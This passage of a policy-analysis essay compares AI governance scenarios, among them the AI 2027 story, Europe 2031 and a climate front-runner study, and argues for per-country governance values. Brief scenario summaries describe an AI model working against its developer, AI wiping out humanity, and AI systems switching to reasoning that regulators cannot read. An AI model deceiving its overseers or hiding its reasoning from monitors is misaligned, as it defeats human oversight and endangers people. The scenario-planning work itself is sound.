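Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a scenario about two fictional companies, OpenBrain, the leading American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. By August 2027 in the scenario, DeepCent has stolen an OpenBrain model and is only two months behind, but China has just 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, compared with 20 per cent for OpenBrain and 70 per cent for all American companies together. AI makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 25 times as fast as it would otherwise be, compared with 10 times in China.

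In October 2027, the public learns that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against the company. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, they keep using it, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, they vote 6–4 for caution, and OpenBrain replaces the model with a weaker one whose reasoning people can read.

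OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown, and by December the two sides have similar systems. OpenBrain gets ahead again because the president shuts down the projects of its five main American rivals and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain. It then has 50 per cent of the world's compute, five times China's share. The Chinese government suspects that its own model is unsafe, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it chooses a safety method that should produce quick results.

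A single world value couldn't describe this ending, because American limits tighten while Chinese ones stay loose. But OpenBrain becomes more careful and gets far more compute at almost the same time, so the story only weakly supports the idea that a country with a two-month lead can slow down alone without falling behind. The two endings also cover only two of the four combinations of strict and loose limits. The race ending begins with loose limits in both countries, and the slowdown ending begins with strict limits only in the United States. Neither begins with strict limits in China alone or in both countries.

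Kokotajlo and colleagues have since revised their dates more than their basic story. In July 2025 they pushed back by 1.5 years their median forecast for a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of the best human programmer faster and more cheaply. In November they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published the scenario, but that their medians were somewhat later. In December they corrected a graph of AI progress and pointed out that Lifland's median for the superhuman coder had originally been 2030.

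Later dates make the story's governance values less certain, because both governments have more time to change their rules and to reach the agreement that is missing at the start of both endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues never meant the slowdown ending as a recommendation, and in July 2026 Larsen was promoting a different plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan called for an international deal including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Larsen suggested spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Of the four combinations, this plan aims for the one where both states are strict.

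#### Europe 2031

*Europe 2031*, published in 2026, treats many American and Chinese decisions as outside Europe's control and explores what Europe's own choices could change. The small group of AI researchers, investors and think-tank staff who wrote it included some who had helped shape European AI law.

In the main story, the United States and China both ban open frontier models, which leaves Europe more dependent on closed American ones. In 2028, while the EU's AI Office is in proceedings against two American developers, AI systems stop reasoning in language that people can read, so the regulators' tools no longer work. The next year the United States begins to ration frontier AI by country and halves the computing capacity that American cloud companies provide to most of Europe. EU governments can't agree on trade retaliation.

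The story shows how the EU's power over market access could disappear without any change in European law. Once American models are scarce and the United States decides who gets them, threatening to keep one out of Europe gives the EU little leverage. A profile that included the EU should therefore give it less influence in scenarios where the United States rations access.

A more hopeful epilogue changes Europe's compute. *Compute Forecast*, the estimate behind the scenario, gives these shares for 2031:

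| | Main story | Epilogue |
|---|---|---|
| United States | just under 70% | about 60% |
| China | about 15% | about 13.5% |
| Europe | about 5% | 15% |
| Rest of the world | about 11% | slightly less |

The forecast measures data-centre power, which overstates China's position. It puts China's present share at 11.5 per cent by power but only about 5 per cent by computing performance. The European figures come from a list of existing and announced data centres of at least 10 megawatts, and companies may never build some of the announced ones.

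Tripling Europe's share would improve its bargaining position but would not by itself produce a frontier developer. In Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, an interviewee says Europe is "so far behind" on frontier language models that it should assume it has lost that competition. Readers can also learn little about stricter regulation from the epilogue, since it mostly varies how much compute Europe has.

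Critics question how freely Europe could choose this future. Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, points out that chips are scarce, so each gigawatt built in Europe is one that Virginia or the Gulf doesn't get, and that American cloud companies will want concessions in return. If those concessions included weaker enforcement, Europe would gain compute but govern AI less strongly. *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* calls the story "a bit arbitrary" because others would be just as plausible, including one where a rush to build data centres lowers European standards and barely reduces American power.

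*Plausible Tomorrow 3*, from the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, makes a similar separation. The AI race has become a contest between the United States and China, and the analysis focuses on what this means for the Netherlands and the EU. This may be the most practical kind of profile for a country outside the lead, which can't choose American or Chinese rules but can prepare for several combinations of them.

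#### A climate study with a front runner

Climate researchers have studied one-sided action more quantitatively. *Making or breaking climate targets* (Kriegler, Riahi and colleagues, 2015), part of the European project AMPERE, compared 13 scenarios using 11 models of energy and the economy. In some scenarios, the EU, or the EU and China together, began ambitious climate policies immediately while other countries continued with moderate ones.

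From 2030 in these scenarios, either the rest of the world gradually adopted the same carbon price by 2050, or nobody followed and the front runner returned to moderate policies. Countries that joined late did not have to make up for their earlier emissions. The table gives the median results for a target of 450 parts per million of greenhouse gases.

| Who takes ambitious action | Highest warming this century | Chance of exceeding 2°C |
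|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 1.9°C | 36% |
| The EU and China first, the rest after 2030 | 2.1°C | 55% |
| The EU first, the rest after 2030 | 2.1°C | 60% |
| Nobody, as moderate policies continue | 3.5°C | 99% |

Fewer models ran the scenario with China as a front runner, so the difference between 55 and 60 per cent is not exact. Among models that ran both scenarios, Kriegler and colleagues found that adding China reduced the chance of exceeding 2°C by 5 to 10 percentage points. If nobody followed, the front runner's early action had a negligible climate benefit.

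Adding China also affected leakage. In one model, the rate fell from 22 per cent with the EU acting alone to 2 per cent with both, partly because industry could no longer move to China to avoid the carbon price. In another, it rose from 49 to 63 per cent, partly because the front runners used more uranium and other countries burned coal instead. A larger group of strict countries usually reduces leakage, but the effect depends on what causes the leakage.

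Delay also had lasting effects, because countries that joined late kept using the coal plants and other equipment they had already built. Depending on the model, 40 to 80 per cent of their extra emissions came after 2030, when they had begun to tighten their policies. Openly released AI models may have a similar effect, because a country that becomes strict in 2030 can't recall weights that its developers released in 2028.

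The AMPERE design is a good model for AI scenarios because it uses separate scenarios for different responses by the followers, so a planner can distinguish what the front runner achieves from what depends on others joining. It also kept the number of scenarios manageable by making only eight of the 13 compulsory for every modelling team.

Early action achieves almost nothing in these scenarios unless others follow, but that result is harder to apply to AI. The EU produces a small share of the world's emissions, and in the scenarios it gives up after 2030. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so even a temporary American slowdown would affect most frontier development. A slowdown by China alone would be closer to the European case.

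The climate models couldn't show whether other countries would follow, because Kriegler and colleagues decided that in advance for each scenario. They acknowledge that explaining the countries' incentives would take other methods, such as game theory. AI scenarios have the same weakness. An exact figure for what happens after China copies American rules doesn't show how likely China is to copy them.

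### When a single axis is enough

A single axis is easier to explain and is sometimes all a planner needs. If the United States and China nearly always tighten or relax their rules together, one value for both describes almost every plausible future. One value is also enough if a single state holds nearly all frontier capability, but it should be that state's value, not a global average.

Whether to use separate values also depends on the decision being made. A hospital needs protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks in all four combinations, so separate values would only complicate its planning. A senator voting on a power to halt American training runs has to consider how China might respond, which a single value for the world would hide.

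#### False precision

Giving each country its own value can make guesses look like knowledge. Suppose a forecaster expects governance strength in 2030 to be 60 in the United States and 30 in China, with a typical error of 20 points on each. If the two errors are unrelated, they partly cancel in the average, which has a typical error of about 14 points. The 30-point gap between the countries has a typical error of about 28 points, nearly as large as the gap.

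The forecaster therefore knows the average better than the difference between countries, which is the main thing a state profile adds. This is a serious objection to precise scores and a good reason to use two or three levels with tests that anyone can check. It is a weaker objection to separating the countries, because reporting only the average hides the forecaster's uncertainty about which country will be strict without reducing it.

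#### Linked policies

The values also depend on each other, since each government watches the other. Suppose the United States has a 30 per cent chance of becoming strict by 2030. China's chance is 60 per cent if the United States becomes strict and 10 per cent if it doesn't, which makes 25 per cent overall. The table compares the correct probabilities with those calculated as if the two decisions were unrelated, with chances of 30 and 25 per cent.

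| Combination | With the link | Without the link |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 18% | 7.5% |
| Only the United States strict | 12% | 22.5% |
| Only China strict | 7% | 17.5% |
| Both loose | 63% | 52.5% |

Ignoring the link raises the estimated chance of a one-sided world from 19 to 40 per cent, which would lead a forecaster to exaggerate the importance of having separate values. The error would go the other way if each government tended to exploit the other's restraint, because one-sided worlds would be more common than simple multiplication gives.

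Forecasters can avoid the problem by estimating one country's policy first and then how the other would respond to each possible policy. The estimates will still be uncertain, but forecasters will have to say whether they expect China to copy, ignore or exploit American limits.

A compromise keeps a single axis but gives it four positions: strict limits in neither country, only in the United States, only in China, or in both. This is almost as easy to explain as a scale from weak to strong, but it produces twice as many combinations as a two-position axis. A planner with room for only three scenarios could drop the least likely position. Merging the two positions where only one country has strict limits would be a mistake, because it would hide whether those limits cover most of the world's frontier compute or very little of it.
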